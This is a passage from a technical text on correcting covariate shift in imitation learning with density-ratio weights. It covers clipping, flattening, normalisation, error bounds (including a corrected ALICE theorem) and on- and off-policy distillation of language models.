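| 10,000 | 100 | 2.00 | 10 |

Flattening shrinks large weights and raises small ones, but a ratio of 10,000 still counts ten times as much as a ratio of 100. Clipping changes only the extreme weights and sets them all to the same value, so it suits a problem where most ratios are moderate and a few are enormous.

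In the car example, clipping the weights at 5 gives an effective sample size of 70% and weighted losses of 0.10 for A and 0.04 for B. Training selects B for any clipping threshold above 2. In samples of 1,000 independent states, clipping at 5 leads to the wrong choice about 0.2% of the time, compared with 10% for α = 0.5.

The bias from clipping is easy to measure. Exact weights average 1 when the expert covers all the learner's states, so the amount cut off is 1 minus the average clipped weight. For the car this is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is the amount by which A's loss is too low. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) proves that the same calculation works with estimated weights if their average error is small.

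In one example, training inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the density ratio is 1/(2√x), which has an infinite second moment. Clipping the ratio at c removes 1/(4c) of the total weight. A threshold of 5 removes 5% of the weight and gives an effective sample size of 64% of the actual sample size, while a threshold of 25 removes only 1% but lowers the effective sample size to 44%. Clipping works much less well when nearly all the learner's states have large ratios. With ten input variables that each shift by one standard deviation, clipping at 5 removes 77% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is still only about 8%.

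Engineers usually estimate the ratio first and then clip it. Wang and Goel instead clip every candidate function while fitting it by least squares. This prevents the estimator from reducing its training error by giving very large weights to a region with many test examples and few training ones. The amount of data their method requires depends on the threshold, not on the higher moments of the true ratio, although their bound on the number of training inputs grows with the fourth power of the threshold. Clipping during fitting also makes the problem non-convex, so there is no general guarantee of finding the best solution efficiently.

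The method was developed for conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The test used wildlife camera photographs of 182 species, with different camera locations in training and testing. The sets were supposed to contain the right species 80% of the time. On average over 30 trials, sets calibrated without weights fell well short of this, while weighted calibration came close with or without clipping. Clipping gave the most consistent results, but with the threshold raised to 40 or 80, the sets contained the right species significantly less often than intended. This is good evidence that clipping stabilises weighted averages with learned ratios, but the experiment did not train a policy or any other predictor with the weights.

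### Normalising the weights

Self-normalisation divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of examples:

Σ r-hat(sᵢ) ℓ(sᵢ) / Σ r-hat(sᵢ).

Normalising the weights cancels any constant factor in them. It also partly cancels chance variation, because a sample with too many verge states has both a larger numerator and a larger denominator. With 1,000 independent demonstrated states, the standard error of A's estimated loss falls from 0.044 to 0.036. Normalising makes the estimate slightly biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

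Normalising the weights within each mini-batch, as Lu and colleagues do for neural networks, can change which policy has the lowest loss, whereas normalising once over the whole dataset does not. In batches of 32 demonstrated states, 52% contain no verge state at all. When a batch does contain one, that state's weight raises the sum it is divided by, so its normalised weight is too low on average. Over many batches, the verge receives 16% of the total weight instead of 20%, though with batches of 256 it receives 19.4%. Dividing by the average weight over the whole dataset avoids the problem.

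Engineers should clip the weights before normalising them, because otherwise the same threshold has a different effect in each batch. They should also record the average weight before normalising, which hides how much weight clipping removed.

### Pareto smoothing

Pareto smoothing, which Vehtari and colleagues developed for Bayesian statistics, estimates how heavy the tail of the weights is. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replaces them with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. This makes the largest weights depend less on chance, and the user does not have to choose a threshold by hand.

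The fit also gives a number k that describes the tail of the weight distribution. When k is above 0.5, the second moment of the weights is infinite, and Vehtari and colleagues regard estimates as unreliable when k is above about 0.7. For two normal distributions, k is 1 minus the square of the training standard deviation divided by the test standard deviation, or 1 − (σ_train/σ_test)². In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, k was 0.44 where weighted learning worked and 0.91 where it failed. Flattening multiplies k by α, so α = 0.5 would reduce k from 0.91 to 0.46.

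The method assumes that the weights vary smoothly, so it doesn't help in the car example, where the weights take only two values. It also can't detect states that are missing from the sample.

### Early tests with learned ratios

In 2019, Grover and colleagues used self-normalised, flattened and clipped weights to correct generative models. They trained a classifier to distinguish real data from a model's samples, and used its odds to give more weight to samples that looked real. Reweighting improved standard measures of image quality and helped to correct simulated trajectories when estimating a policy's reward.

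In *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, Sinha and colleagues applied the idea to replay data, the stored experience that a reinforcement-learning agent reuses. A classifier compared recent experience with the whole store, and its odds, flattened and normalised, gave more weight to states the current policy was likely to visit. With these weights, two standard algorithms learned faster on simulated robots. As in ALICE, the target distribution changed with the policy. But the stored data came from earlier versions of the same policy, so the two samples probably overlapped much more than a learner's states and an expert's do.

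Pandian and Baheri later used classifier odds to compute clipped weights for corrupted demonstrations, but none of these experiments tested whether a flattened learner-to-expert ratio improves cloning.

### Choosing α or c

The most convenient way to choose α is to train a policy with each candidate value and compare the policies on held-out demonstrations. If those demonstrations are unweighted, A would score better than B, as it does in cloning, so this method would select an α below 0.36.

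If the weights are exact, importance-weighted cross-validation avoids this by giving the held-out examples the full ratio, even when training used a flattened one. But an engineer who flattens the weights because r-hat is unreliable still relies on r-hat to decide how much to flatten. If the estimated verge weight is 0.5, as it was when the flow equation had no data on wrong actions, this validation also selects A. Shimodaira's information criterion has the same weakness, because it adds a penalty for sampling variability to the fully weighted training loss. It also suits only simple parametric models.

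Wang and Goel point out that cross-validation may select very different values of the threshold c on different random splits. The least-squares objective for the ratio contains the squares of the weights, so a few examples can dominate it when c is high. They suggest adding a penalty that increases with c. This method chooses c to estimate the ratio well, and that value may not be the best one for training a policy.

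Running each candidate policy in the simulator avoids the ratio altogether, but it requires a measure of success, which imitation learning usually lacks. Engineers may be able to substitute another measure, such as the share of time spent on the verge, which in the car example would be 20% for A, 3% for B and 2% for the expert. Engineers could also ask the expert to label a small sample of states from each candidate's rollouts. About 100 independent states from each would normally be enough to distinguish A's error rate of 20% from B's 4.85%, and labelling them takes the expert far less time than labelling a training set.

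Convergence is a poor guide to how well the learned policy drives. When α is below 0.36, the weights from A's rollouts select A again, so training stops alternating between A and B and settles on A, the worse driver.

### Averaging over exponents

Zhang, Xie and Zhang fit a linear model for each exponent α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then average the 11 models instead of choosing one. They set each model's share of the average to minimise the sum of a squared distance and a variance penalty. The distance is between the average's predictions on the test inputs and those of the fully weighted model, which has little bias in large samples. They multiply the variance penalty by either 2 or log n.

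For misspecified models, the average eventually predicts as well as the best possible combination of the candidates. For correctly specified models with a penalty that grows with n, the average moves towards equal weights. The proofs assume a bounded ratio and a sufficiently accurate estimate of it. In simulations with 50 to 200 labelled examples, no single exponent was always best. Equal weights did well when data were scarce and noisy, while stronger corrections did better when the noise was low.

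They also predicted birth weights in the United States in 2024 from birth records of 2016. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they compared every method's squared error with that of the best method in that repetition. The table gives the average gap in hundredths of a square kilogram:

| Labelled births | Averaging (log n) | α by weighted cross-validation | Equal weights | Full ratio | Clipped at 90th percentile |
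|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At every sample size, averaging had the smallest gap and the full ratio did worse than equal weights. The differences were small, though. With 50 births, averaging improved on equal weights by less than a thousandth of a square kilogram. Clipping made almost no difference at the one threshold tested.

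Applying this to imitation would take more than a change of model, because the candidates for birth weight are all tested on the same 2024 population, whereas each policy visits its own states. The 11 candidates would have 11 different test distributions, and their average would have another. Averaging actions can also be dangerous, because if one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, their average drives straight into it.

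## How error in the ratio enters the performance guarantee

Estimation error changes the weights, as flattening and clipping do. If the ratio is exact and the weighted loss is at most ε at every step, the extra cost is at most uTε. Theorem 4 of Spencer and colleagues extends this bound to estimated ratios by adding a term for the error in r-hat. As published, that term can be zero even when the weights are badly wrong, but a small change to the proof corrects the theorem.

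### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that at every step the weighted loss is at most ε and the average of r-hat(s) − r(s) over the expert's states is at most g. The theorem then states that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Tu(ε + g).

The proof bounds the extra cost at a single step. Let z(s) be the expected extra cost of the learner's action in state s if the expert acts from then on. Then z(s) is at most u × e(s), where e(s) is again the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's. Averages below are over the expert's states unless stated otherwise.

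1. By the performance difference lemma, the extra cost at this step is the average of z over the learner's states.
2. By the importance-weighting identity, this equals the average of r × z.
3. Adding and subtracting r-hat splits it into the average of r-hat × z plus the average of (r − r-hat) × z.
4. Since z is at most u × e, the average of r-hat × z is at most u times the weighted loss, and so at most uε.
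5. Spencer and colleagues replace z with u in the remaining average, which gives u times the average of r − r-hat, and they bound this by ug.

Adding up the T steps gives the theorem. The mistake is in step 5. Where r-hat is too large, r − r-hat is negative, so replacing z with the larger number u lowers the result, which is then no longer an upper bound.

The paper also makes two smaller mistakes. First, the theorem assumes an upper bound on the average of r-hat − r, but step 5 needs one on the average of r − r-hat. As stated, weights of zero everywhere would satisfy the assumption with g = 0, because their average error is −1. Every policy would then have a weighted loss of zero, and the theorem would guarantee that it matches the expert. Second, the paper defines the loss with the true ratio, while the proof uses r-hat. With the true ratio, the bound uTε holds without any error term, but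 nobody can compute that loss.

### Why the average error can be zero

Correcting the sign does not fix step 5, because positive and negative errors still cancel. If the expert visits every state the learner visits, r averages 1 over the expert's states, so setting every weight to 1 gives an average error of zero. But equal weights are plain cloning, so the theorem would give cloning the same guarantee as weighting by the exact ratio, even though cloning does not correct for covariate shift.

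The calculation for policy A takes only a few numbers:

| | Road | Verge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of time | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |
| True ratio r | 0.816 | 10 | |
| Share × (r − 1) | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| A's loss with equal weights | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the cost counts disagreements, u is 1. The theorem then predicts that A disagrees with the expert in at most 2% of its own steps, but the true figure is 20%. A makes all its mistakes on the verge, where the weights are too low, and the excess weight on the road cancels this shortfall.

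The error term is also about zero for any other weights that average 1, however inaccurate they are. This would apply to KLIEP, which imposes that condition, and to Enabe and Provasi's method, which builds it into the network. For example, the flow equation returned a verge weight of 0.5 when it had no data on wrong actions. With a road weight of 1.01, the average is 1, and the predicted disagreement rate for A is 1%, one-twentieth of the true rate.

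The current version of the paper, dated 11 February 2021, still has the signed average in both the theorem and the proof.

### Absolute error and missing weight

To repair the proof, apply the limit z ≤ u × e while the average is still over the learner's states. The extra cost at each step is then at most u times the learner's disagreement rate on its own states. That rate is the average of r × e, which splits into

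average of r-hat × e + average of (r − r-hat) × e.

This is an equality, and it shows that errors in the ratio matter only in states where the learner makes mistakes. Since e lies between 0 and 1, the second average can't exceed the average absolute error δ. If the weighted loss, computed with r-hat, is at most ε at every step, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uT(ε + δ).

With equal weights, δ for policy A is 0.98 × 0.184 + 0.02 × 9 = 0.36. The bound on its disagreement rate is 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.38, which is valid but nearly twice the true rate.

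Only weights that are too small can make the measured loss too low, so we can replace δ with the missing weight, the average of max(r − r-hat, 0). For A with equal weights, the missing weight is 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, and the bound becomes 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. The bound is exact here because A is always wrong on the verge and never wrong on the road.

| Road weight | Verge weight | A's weighted loss | Plus missing weight | Plus δ |
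|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.010 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.816 | 5.7 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.816 | 10 (exact) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.816 | 19 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Both bounds assume that the expert visits every state the learner reaches. If the learner spends some of its time in states without demonstrations, that share of time has to be added to each bound.

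An engineer who doesn't know r can't compute the missing weight, but can find a lower bound for it. If the weights average 1, the excess and missing weight are equal, so the missing weight is δ/2. This is also the total variation distance between the reweighted demonstrations and the learner's states, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of states. If a new classifier tries to tell equal numbers of reweighted demonstrations and rollout states apart, and is right on a fraction a of a large held-out sample, the missing weight is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. For A and the unweighted demonstrations, the best possible accuracy was 59%, which gives 0.18. An accuracy near 50% is less informative, because the classifier may be too weak to find the difference.

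### Too little weight and too much

If the weights are too low, the weighted loss understates a policy's error. With a verge weight of 0.5, A appears to be wrong in 1% of its steps when the true figure is 20%, and the gap can't be detected from the weighted loss. An overestimate can only make a policy look worse than it is, so the measured loss is still a valid upper bound on the true loss.

Overestimates can still lead to the wrong policy, because a learner with limited capacity then concentrates on the wrong states. Suppose a third policy is always right on the verge but wrong in 30% of road steps. With exact weights for A's states, its loss is 0.24 and A's is 0.20, so training selects A. If the verge weight is overestimated as 19, A's loss rises to 0.38 and training selects the third policy, although it makes more mistakes than A on A's states.

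This asymmetry is a reason to prefer weights that are slightly too large to ones that are slightly too small when checking a policy for failures. But the usual adjustments, such as clipping, flattening and penalties on large weights, lower the weights of states that the expert rarely demonstrates.

### A bound with squared error

Least-squares estimators reduce the squared error of the ratio, and most of the convergence theory is about squared error too. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

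average of (r − r-hat) × e ≤ D × √(average of e²),

where D is the root-mean-square error of r-hat over the expert's states. The guarantee becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uT[ε + D√(average of e²)].

Since e² is never larger than e, the average of e² is at most the policy's disagreement rate on the demonstrations, which is easy to measure.

For A with equal weights, D is 1.29 and √0.02 is 0.14. Their product is 0.18, so the bound on the disagreement rate is 0.02 + 0.18, or about 0.20, well below the 0.38 from absolute error. In general, the squared version is tighter than the absolute one when √(average of e²) is less than δ/D. That is most likely when the learner makes few mistakes on the demonstrations and the errors in the ratio are not concentrated in a tiny fraction of states.

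The squared version of the bound can even be tighter than the version with missing weight if a policy's mistakes are random. Policy B errs at random in 5% of road steps, so its average e² is only 0.00245. Suppose B's true weights are 0.99 on the road and 1.5 on the verge, but an engineer uses equal weights. The upper bound on B's disagreement rate is then 0.053 with the squared version and 0.059 with missing weight, while the true rate is 0.0485.

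The squared version is useless when the ratio has an infinite second moment. In the earlier example with a ratio of 1/(2√x), equal weights have an absolute error of 0.5 but an infinite squared error. Replacing δ with D without including the factor for the learner's mistakes never improves the guarantee, because D is at least as large as δ.

### How much bias clipping can cause

Clipping an exact ratio r at c can only lower the weights, so the bias in the measured loss is at most the average weight removed, which is the average of max(r − c, 0). For the car with c = 5, the bias and this bound are both 0.10.

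If the ratio has a finite second moment, the bias is at most

(average of r²)/(4c),

because r − c can never exceed r²/(4c). (Rearranging the inequality (r − 2c)² ≥ 0 proves this.) For the car, the limit is 2.65/20 = 0.13. Doubling c halves the limit on the bias, but allows larger weights and therefore more variance. Liu and colleagues, in their work on unbounded ratios, accordingly set the threshold according to the number of unlabelled examples.

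With an estimated ratio, the missing weight in each state is the larger of r − r-hat and r − c, or zero if both are negative. The average missing weight is therefore at most its average before clipping plus the average excess of r over c. Clipping can also reduce overestimates. If the estimated verge weight is 19, clipping it at 12 lowers δ from 0.18 to 0.04 without creating any missing weight.

The same calculation works for flattening. With an exponent of 0.5, the missing weight is 0.137 and A's flattened loss is 0.063, so the bound is again 0.20.

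### When the correction has the better guarantee

If cloning achieves a loss of ε_c on the expert's states and the ratio bound is C, its extra cost is at most TCuε_c. The guarantee for weighted training, uT(ε + δ), is lower only if

δ < Cε_c − ε.

In the car example, cloning selects A, for which Cε_c is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. Weighted training can select B, whose loss under its own exact weights is 0.0485, so δ must be below about 0.15 for weighted training to have the smaller bound. If the road weight is exact, the estimated verge weight can be as high as about 9 and still meet this condition, although the correct value for B is 1.5.

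A small C leaves far less room for error in the ratio. Suppose C is 2, the cloned policy is wrong on 2% of the expert's states, and the reweighted policy has a weighted loss of 2%. For reweighting to have the better guarantee, the ratio's average absolute error must be below 0.02. Few estimators could achieve this from a few dozen demonstrations, so cloning would normally have the better guarantee.

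A large C makes the condition easy to meet, mostly because it makes the cloning guarantee weak. With C = 10,000 and ε_c = 0.02, the condition allows δ to be almost 200, but ε + δ is informative about a disagreement rate only when it is below 1. The other cloning bound, T²ε_c, also applies, so T/u should replace C in the condition when T/u is smaller.

The same bound lets us compare reweighting with cloning, which is the case where r-hat is 1 everywhere. The cloned policy's disagreement rate on its own states is at most ε_c plus the missing weight when all weights equal 1. Reweighting improves the bound if it lowers this sum. The bound leaves out sampling error, which estimated weights usually increase. Zhang and colleagues include both effects in their list of what determines the best strength of correction: the size of the shift, the tail of the ratio, the accuracy of its estimate, the noise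 and the degree of misspecification.

In most applications the guarantee will be too loose to certify a policy. It adds the full ratio error δ to the weighted loss, as if the learner were wrong wherever the ratio is wrong. A policy with a weighted loss of 3% and a ratio error of 0.3 has a bound of 33%, even if its true disagreement rate is close to 3%. The bound is more useful for identifying which errors are dangerous than for predicting how well a policy will perform.

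### Weights from the previous policy

In ALICE's training loop, the rollouts of one policy supply weights for training the next. Even if those weights are exact for the old policy, they are wrong for the new one. The average absolute difference between the two ratios equals

Σ |d_old(s) − d_new(s)|,

where d_old and d_new are the state distributions of the old and new policies. The ratio error for the new policy is therefore at most the estimation error for the old policy plus this distance.

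When A's exact weights lead to the choice of B, B has a weighted loss of 0.04. B spends 97% of its time on the road, compared with A's 80%, so the road states are missing 0.17 of the weight and the bound on B's loss is 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21. B's true loss on its own states is only 0.0485. The bound is loose because B is wrong in just 5% of road steps, so the missing weight leaves out only 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085 of its loss.

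To see how this error grows, imagine running the old and new policies side by side with identical chance events. They remain in the same state until they first choose different actions. If they do so with probability at most x at each step, they have separated before step t with probability at most (t − 1)x. Averaged over the T steps, the missing weight is at most

x(T − 1)/2.

On a 1,000-step task, an update that changes one action in 10,000 can add up to 0.05 to the disagreement rate. Multiplying this increase by uT gives a total cost of roughly uxT²/2, so in the worst case the cost again grows with the square of the horizon.

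Forward training avoids this error because the policies that determine the states at each step are already frozen. The no-regret argument for a single policy avoids it in a different way, by evaluating each policy with weights from its own rollouts. If those weights are estimates, the guarantee for the best policy in the sequence becomes

J(best policy) ≤ J(expert) + uT(ε_N + γ_N + average missing weight over the N rounds),

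where the best fixed policy's loss ε_N and the regret γ_N are now calculated with the estimated weights. Validation also relies on estimated ratios, so a policy can win simply because its failures receive too little weight.

### How weight errors change the trained policy

The bounds so far limit the difference between a trained policy's measured and true losses. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, instead compare a predictor trained with estimated weights to one trained with exact weights. They call a learning algorithm distributionally stable if a small change in the weights can cause only a small change in the resulting predictor's loss on any input.

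They prove this for kernel methods with a convex loss and a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the predictor. Take two sets of weights w and w′ for the same examples, each adding up to 1, and let h and h′ be the resulting predictors. Each predictor minimises its own objective, and the curvature of the penalty implies that

2λ‖h − h′‖² ≤ Σ |wᵢ − w′ᵢ| × |difference in loss on example i|.

Let σ be the most that the loss can change per unit change in a prediction, and κ the most that a prediction can change per unit of ‖h − h′‖. Each difference in loss is then at most σκ‖h − h′‖. Dividing both sides by 2λ‖h − h′‖ limits the distance between the predictors, and multiplying that distance by σκ gives

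change in loss on any input ≤ (σ²κ²/2λ) × Σ |wᵢ − w′ᵢ|.

If σ = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, moving 1% of the total weight from one group of examples to another changes the loss by at most 0.1.

The choice between A and B is not stable in this way. Raising the verge weight from just below 2.45 times the road weight to just above it switches the choice from A to B, and the loss on the verge falls from 1 to 0. The proof also requires convexity, which most neural network policies lack. A stronger penalty makes the predictor less sensitive to errors in the weights, but also less responsive to correct weights.

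Cortes and colleagues show that when weights come from counting examples in groups, the accuracy depends mainly on the rarest group in the training data. The difference from exact weighting shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that group's count in the unlabelled data, so collecting more examples of common states helps little. The theorem doesn't apply directly to imitation because it assumes that the labelled examples are a subset of the unlabelled ones, and demonstrations are not a subset of the learner's rollouts.

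They tested the weights on nine regression datasets with artificial selection bias. For each dataset, they tried ten random biases and kept the one for which exact weights helped most. Relative to no weights, weights estimated by grouping examples with a decision tree and counting them reduced the error on all nine datasets, while kernel mean matching increased it on four. For California house prices, the normalised squared error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with exact weights, 0.375 with the decision tree and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. Estimated weights can therefore be worse than none, even on problems chosen because exact weights work well. The theorem does not exclude this, since it compares estimated weights only with exact ones.

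### Ratio error in policy gradients

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, analyse the same kind of error in reinforcement learning from recorded data. Their algorithm uses an estimated state ratio to calculate the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. It also needs an estimate of the expected future reward for each action. The proof takes the absolute value of the ratio error before averaging, as the repaired version of Theorem 4 does, and then uses Cauchy–Schwarz to replace it with the root-mean-square error D. The ratio's contribution to the error in the gradient is at most

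D × G × V/p,

where G limits how fast the action probabilities change with the parameters, V is the largest expected future reward, and p is the smallest probability that the recorded policy gives to any action. Errors in the reward estimates add a second term, which grows with the second moment of the ratio. (In bounding that term, the proof omits a cross-product, but this affects only a constant factor.)

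The guarantee is that the squared slope of the expected reward, averaged over the updates, shrinks towards a floor that depends on the squared errors of the two estimates. Training therefore approaches a point where small changes to the policy bring little improvement, but the policy at that point may still be far from the best one. Theorem 4 is stronger in this respect because it bounds the total cost itself, but it assumes a policy that already has a small weighted loss and gives no method for finding one.

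The gradient result measures the ratio error separately for each policy in the sequence, so weights computed for an earlier policy add to the error. To keep the estimates current, the algorithm continues training the same ratio network after every policy update, with 50 ratio steps per update in the experiments. It also treats any action the recorded policy never takes as leading to a state with no reward and no exit. This makes the reward estimate pessimistic, much as adding the share of uncovered states makes the imitation bound pessimistic.

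They tested the algorithm on CartPole and a simulation of HIV treatment, with ten runs of each. On both tasks, it eventually outperformed an otherwise similar algorithm without the state ratio. On CartPole, the two performed similarly while the new policy still resembled the one that had produced the data, and the gap widened as the new policy became less like it. On the HIV task, the algorithm without the ratio barely improved on the recorded policy. The estimated ratio was accurate enough to help in both cases, although both tasks supplied rewards and a wide range of recorded actions. The policy that produced the data chose all of its actions at random on CartPole and 30% of them at random on the HIV task.

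### Is the combined loss doubly robust?

Spencer and colleagues give a different guarantee for their third loss, which weights each demonstrated state and compares the next states that follow from the learner's and the expert's actions:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T(ε + uδ),

once absolute error replaces the signed average. The recovery cost u no longer multiplies ε because this loss already measures the extra cost of an action, provided that the test functions include the expert's expected future cost. The ratio error still needs the factor u, since a state with the wrong weight may be one where a mistake is expensive.

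The combined bound can be much tighter. For policy B with equal weights, the repaired Theorem 4 with missing weight limits the extra cost per step to 0.9 × (0.049 + 0.010) = 0.053. The combined loss is 0.049 × 0.206 = 0.010, and adding 0.9 × 0.010 for the missing weight gives a bound of 0.019. B's true extra cost is 0.010 per step. The combined bound can use missing weight only if the learner's action is never better than the expert's, as in the car example. Otherwise, giving too much weight to states where the learner improves on the expert can hide its mistakes elsewhere. The bound then needs the absolute error instead, and u must limit the size of gains as well as losses.

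Spencer and colleagues call this loss doubly robust. In statistics, the term describes an estimator that combines two models and converges to the right answer if either of them is correct. The combined loss fails both parts of this test:

- **Wrong ratio, correct test function.** With equal weights and the exact future cost as the test function, A's loss is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. Its true extra cost is 0.18.
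- **Correct ratio, wrong test function.** If the only test functions are constants, every policy has a loss of zero, whatever the weights.

The combined loss therefore needs both components to be accurate. Its guarantee lacks two terms that appear in the guarantees of the other losses, but the loss does not protect against errors in the density ratio.

Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyse an estimator that does have this protection. It uses a pilot model, a separate predictor fitted to the labelled data. The pilot supplies approximate labels for the test inputs, and the weighted training data correct the pilot's mistakes. For squared loss, the excess loss on the test distribution is at most

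4 × (root-mean-square ratio error) × (root-mean-square pilot error),

plus terms that depend on the sample sizes and the complexity of the model class. Because the two errors multiply, the main term vanishes if either model is exact. ALICE's bounds add the ratio error instead, so nothing else in the method can compensate for it.

A similar estimate is possible for disagreements in imitation learning. The pilot would be a stand-in for the expert, and the estimate of the learner's loss would be

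average over rollouts of the disagreement with the pilot
+ average over demonstrations of r-hat × (disagreement with the expert − disagreement with the pilot).

Suppose the pilot is always right on the road but chooses the wrong action half the time on the verge. A then disagrees with the pilot in 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 of A's steps. With a verge weight of 5 instead of 10, the correction adds 0.02 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the estimate is 0.15. The true loss is 0.20, and the ordinary weighted loss would be 0.10. Using the pilot therefore halves the error caused by the wrong weight, from 0.10 to 0.05. If the pilot matched the expert perfectly, the estimate would be 0.20 for any weights.

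This calculation evaluates a given policy and works even if the learner can't represent the expert. Lee and Ma's theorem about training instead assumes that the model class contains the correct predictor. Under that assumption, unweighted training would also succeed with enough data covering the test inputs. Neither version can correct the pilot in states without demonstrations, where the estimate depends entirely on the pilot's predictions.

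## Language models, where the ratio can be computed

For a car or a robot, engineers have to estimate the density ratio from samples. When the expert (teacher) and the learner (student) are both language models, engineers can calculate the ratio because both models can assign a probability to the same text. This removes almost all of the ratio error δ. The remaining difficulty is variance. The exact weights differ so much between texts that a few can outweigh all the rest.

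### A product of probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its state is the prefix, meaning everything written so far. Only one sequence of tokens produces a given prefix, so a model's probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens along the way. The density ratio of the prefix before token t is therefore

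r(prefix) = Π from s = 1 to t − 1 of student(token s | tokens before it) / teacher(token s | tokens before it).

Each model supplies its half of the ratio in a single pass over finished text, which is much faster than writing the text.

For an agent that uses tools, the prefix also contains the environment's replies, such as search results or program output. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probabilities of these replies cancel in the ratio. Each reply's probability depends on the history and the latest action, but not on which model chose the action, so the same factor appears in the numerator and the denominator. Engineers can therefore compute the ratio without knowing how the environment works.

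The missing-action problem that made the flow equation fail doesn't arise either, because a prefix can be reached by only one route, and the teacher's recording contains every step of it. The car, by contrast, can reach the verge by many routes, and the ratio there sums over all of them, including routes that begin with a wrong action the expert never took.

The drawback is that there are far more states. Two texts that differ in one early word remain different states until the end, so the long products that the flow equation avoids are needed again.

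Small numerical errors can also add up over a long text. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, note that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model often compute slightly different probabilities. If one of them made every token's probability 0.1% too high, the product over 10,000 tokens would be wrong by a factor of about 22,000. Independent random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 10%.

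### What happens in a hundred tokens

Suppose only two tokens are possible. At every position, the teacher gives the common token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.8. Each common token in the teacher's text multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889, and each rare token multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2. The average factor is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the ratio averages 1 over the teacher's texts, whatever their length.

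A typical 100-token teacher text contains ten rare tokens, so its ratio is 0.889⁹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 0.026. A few texts with much larger ratios keep the average at 1. About one teacher text in 500 contains 20 or more rare tokens, as a typical student text does, and these texts carry 54% of the total weight.

The second moment grows by a factor of 0.9 × 0.889² + 0.1 × 2² = 1.111 per token, so each token multiplies the effective sample size by 0.9. After 100 tokens, the effective sample size is 0.003% of the actual one, so a million texts count as about 27.

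The texts that contribute most to the second moment have about 36 rare tokens, and the teacher writes fewer than one such text in ten billion. A sample of a few thousand texts would contain none of them, so an engineer who computed the effective sample size from that sample would get a figure far above 0.003% and could easily miss the problem.

Flattening the ratio helps, but the exponent α has to be smaller for longer texts. The last three columns give the effective sample size:

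| Tokens | Typical ratio | Full ratio | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 35% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.003% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | practically 0 | 53% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 94% |

For small exponents, the loss depends roughly on α² times the length, so a text 100 times longer needs an exponent ten times smaller to keep the same loss. But such small exponents correct very little. With α = 0.1, rare tokens make up 10.8% of the weighted text, compared with 10% of the teacher's text and 20% of the student's.

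Two real models assign nearly the same probability to many tokens and very different probabilities to a few, so the numbers will vary between pairs of models. The variance still grows exponentially with length if the average difference per token stays about the same.

### Letting the student write

The correction is unnecessary if the student generates the training text, because the prefixes then already follow the student's distribution and their density ratio is 1. In on-policy distillation, which is DAgger with probabilities as labels, the student answers a prompt, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token after every prefix in that answer. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student's probabilities to the teacher's.

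This is exactly true only if the text is sampled from the current student, with the same sampling settings as at deployment, and is used for only one update. That update changes the student, so the old text then comes from a slightly different policy.

Even with fresh text, the usual training step holds the prefixes fixed when it calculates the gradient of the loss, so it leaves out the effect of early tokens on later prefixes. Like refitting in ALICE, this procedure searches for a stable policy, which may not be the best one.

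Generation takes the most time. A model can score a whole text in one pass but has to write it token by token, and it has to write new text every round. In an experiment in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a student with about four billion parameters took 128 seconds per round to write its answers and 75 seconds to train on them. The teacher also has to score new text throughout training. Agents need their tools to keep running too. Liao and colleagues ran up to 32 Python processes at once for mathematics problems, and their search tool occupied 80 gigabytes of GPU memory.

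### ReOPD

Liao and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by training on recorded teacher histories. In their method, ReOPD (Replayed-Prefix On-Policy Distillation), the student writes the next action after a history cut off at some step. The teacher scores that action token by token, but the environment never executes it. The next example starts from a recorded history again, so the student writes only the tokens within the current step and everything before that step comes from the teacher.

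They compare the resulting training loss with an ideal loss, which uses the student's own histories and the best possible advice in each of them. The difference is at most

Σ over steps of [2B × (total variation distance between the student's histories and the training histories) + average teacher error on the training histories],

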